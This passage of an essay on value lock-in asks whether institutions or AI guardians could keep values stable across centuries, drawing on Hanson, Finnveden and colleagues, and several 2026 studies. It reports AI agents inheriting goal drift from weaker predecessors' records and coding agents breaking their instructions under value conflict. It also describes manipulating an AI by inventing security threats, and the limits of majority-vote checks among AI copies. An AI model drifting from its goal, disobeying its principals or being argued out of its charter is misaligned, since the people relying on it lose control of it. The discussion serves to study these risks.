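In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it tends to decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that as programmers add features, they connect parts of a program that used to be separate. Each change makes the next one harder, and eventually the owners throw the program away and start again. Hanson thinks that legal systems and empires decay in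 similar ways. He cites a 2023 study of hundreds of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that the states' risk of ending rose for about two centuries after they formed and then levelled off.

These examples show what happens to things that people keep altering. An unaltered computer game from 1985 still plays exactly as it did when run on a program that imitates the old computer. Finnveden and colleagues would keep the original AI unaltered in the same way. But a government, unlike a game, must respond to new inventions, migrations and enemies. An institution could avoid this by stopping all technological progress, but it would then be helpless against any rival that continued.

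*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested how well AI agents kept to the goal of maximising profits for an imaginary hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to it, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the records of weaker agents that had drifted from it, they often drifted too and didn't correct the mistake. This is worrying for any institution that passes work from one AI to the next. Resetting an AI erases what it has learned, but the fresh copy still has to read its predecessor's files to find out what is going on.

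*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested programming agents whose instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily broke the instructions but were much less willing to give up the values, and violations tended to increase as they read more arguments for breaking the rules. Founders would therefore do better to train a constitution into an AI than to give it as instructions. The experiments also showed that outsiders might exploit an AI's values by inventing a security problem. A foreign power could likewise try to convince a constitution's guardian that only suspending the constitution would save the country.

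Both studies used current models on short tasks, without the supervisors and repeated checks that Finnveden and colleagues propose. A majority vote among copies should remove random errors, but it would not help against an argument that misled all of them, and someone would have a million years to find such an argument.

Another objection is that nobody can state a nation's values precisely enough to preserve them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that value systems are too complex and too implicit for anyone to express as a mathematical function, but it also says language models have avoided much of this difficulty by learning people's implicit values from text and feedback. Founders could therefore preserve values they could not write down, but they would still have to decide whose values to use. Danes disagree about immigration, religion and the monarchy, so an AI that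 learned from all of them would have to preserve their disagreements or settle on a version of Denmark that many Danes had voted against.

Lock-in is more plausible for simple rules than for rich traditions. An AI could check fairly easily whether someone had moved a border, but to preserve Islam or socialism it would have to decide what the tradition requires in situations that no earlier believer imagined. After enough such decisions, nobody could be sure that the founders would have agreed with them.

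### People who leave

Even perfect laws can't preserve a nation if everyone leaves. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The wall kept most of the rest in until it opened in November 1989, and East Germany ceased to exist eleven months later.

A dominant institution would have a further reason to stop people from leaving, because emigrants could build a rival in unclaimed space and return with an army. Finnveden and colleagues think it would have to prevent unauthorised space travel, at least until it controlled every place anyone could reach. After that it could let people move freely, since they would still be in its territory. In a world of many well-defended countries, people could leave one only if another let them in.

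A group can also last while letting its members leave. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, baptise people only when they are old enough to choose. About 85% of those who grow up Amish decide to join, and families are so large that the population doubles roughly every 20 years. AI might make the choice harder by offering each young person a tempting life outside. A community that no longer trusted its young people to stay could design children who would never want to leave, but baptism would then no longer be a choice.
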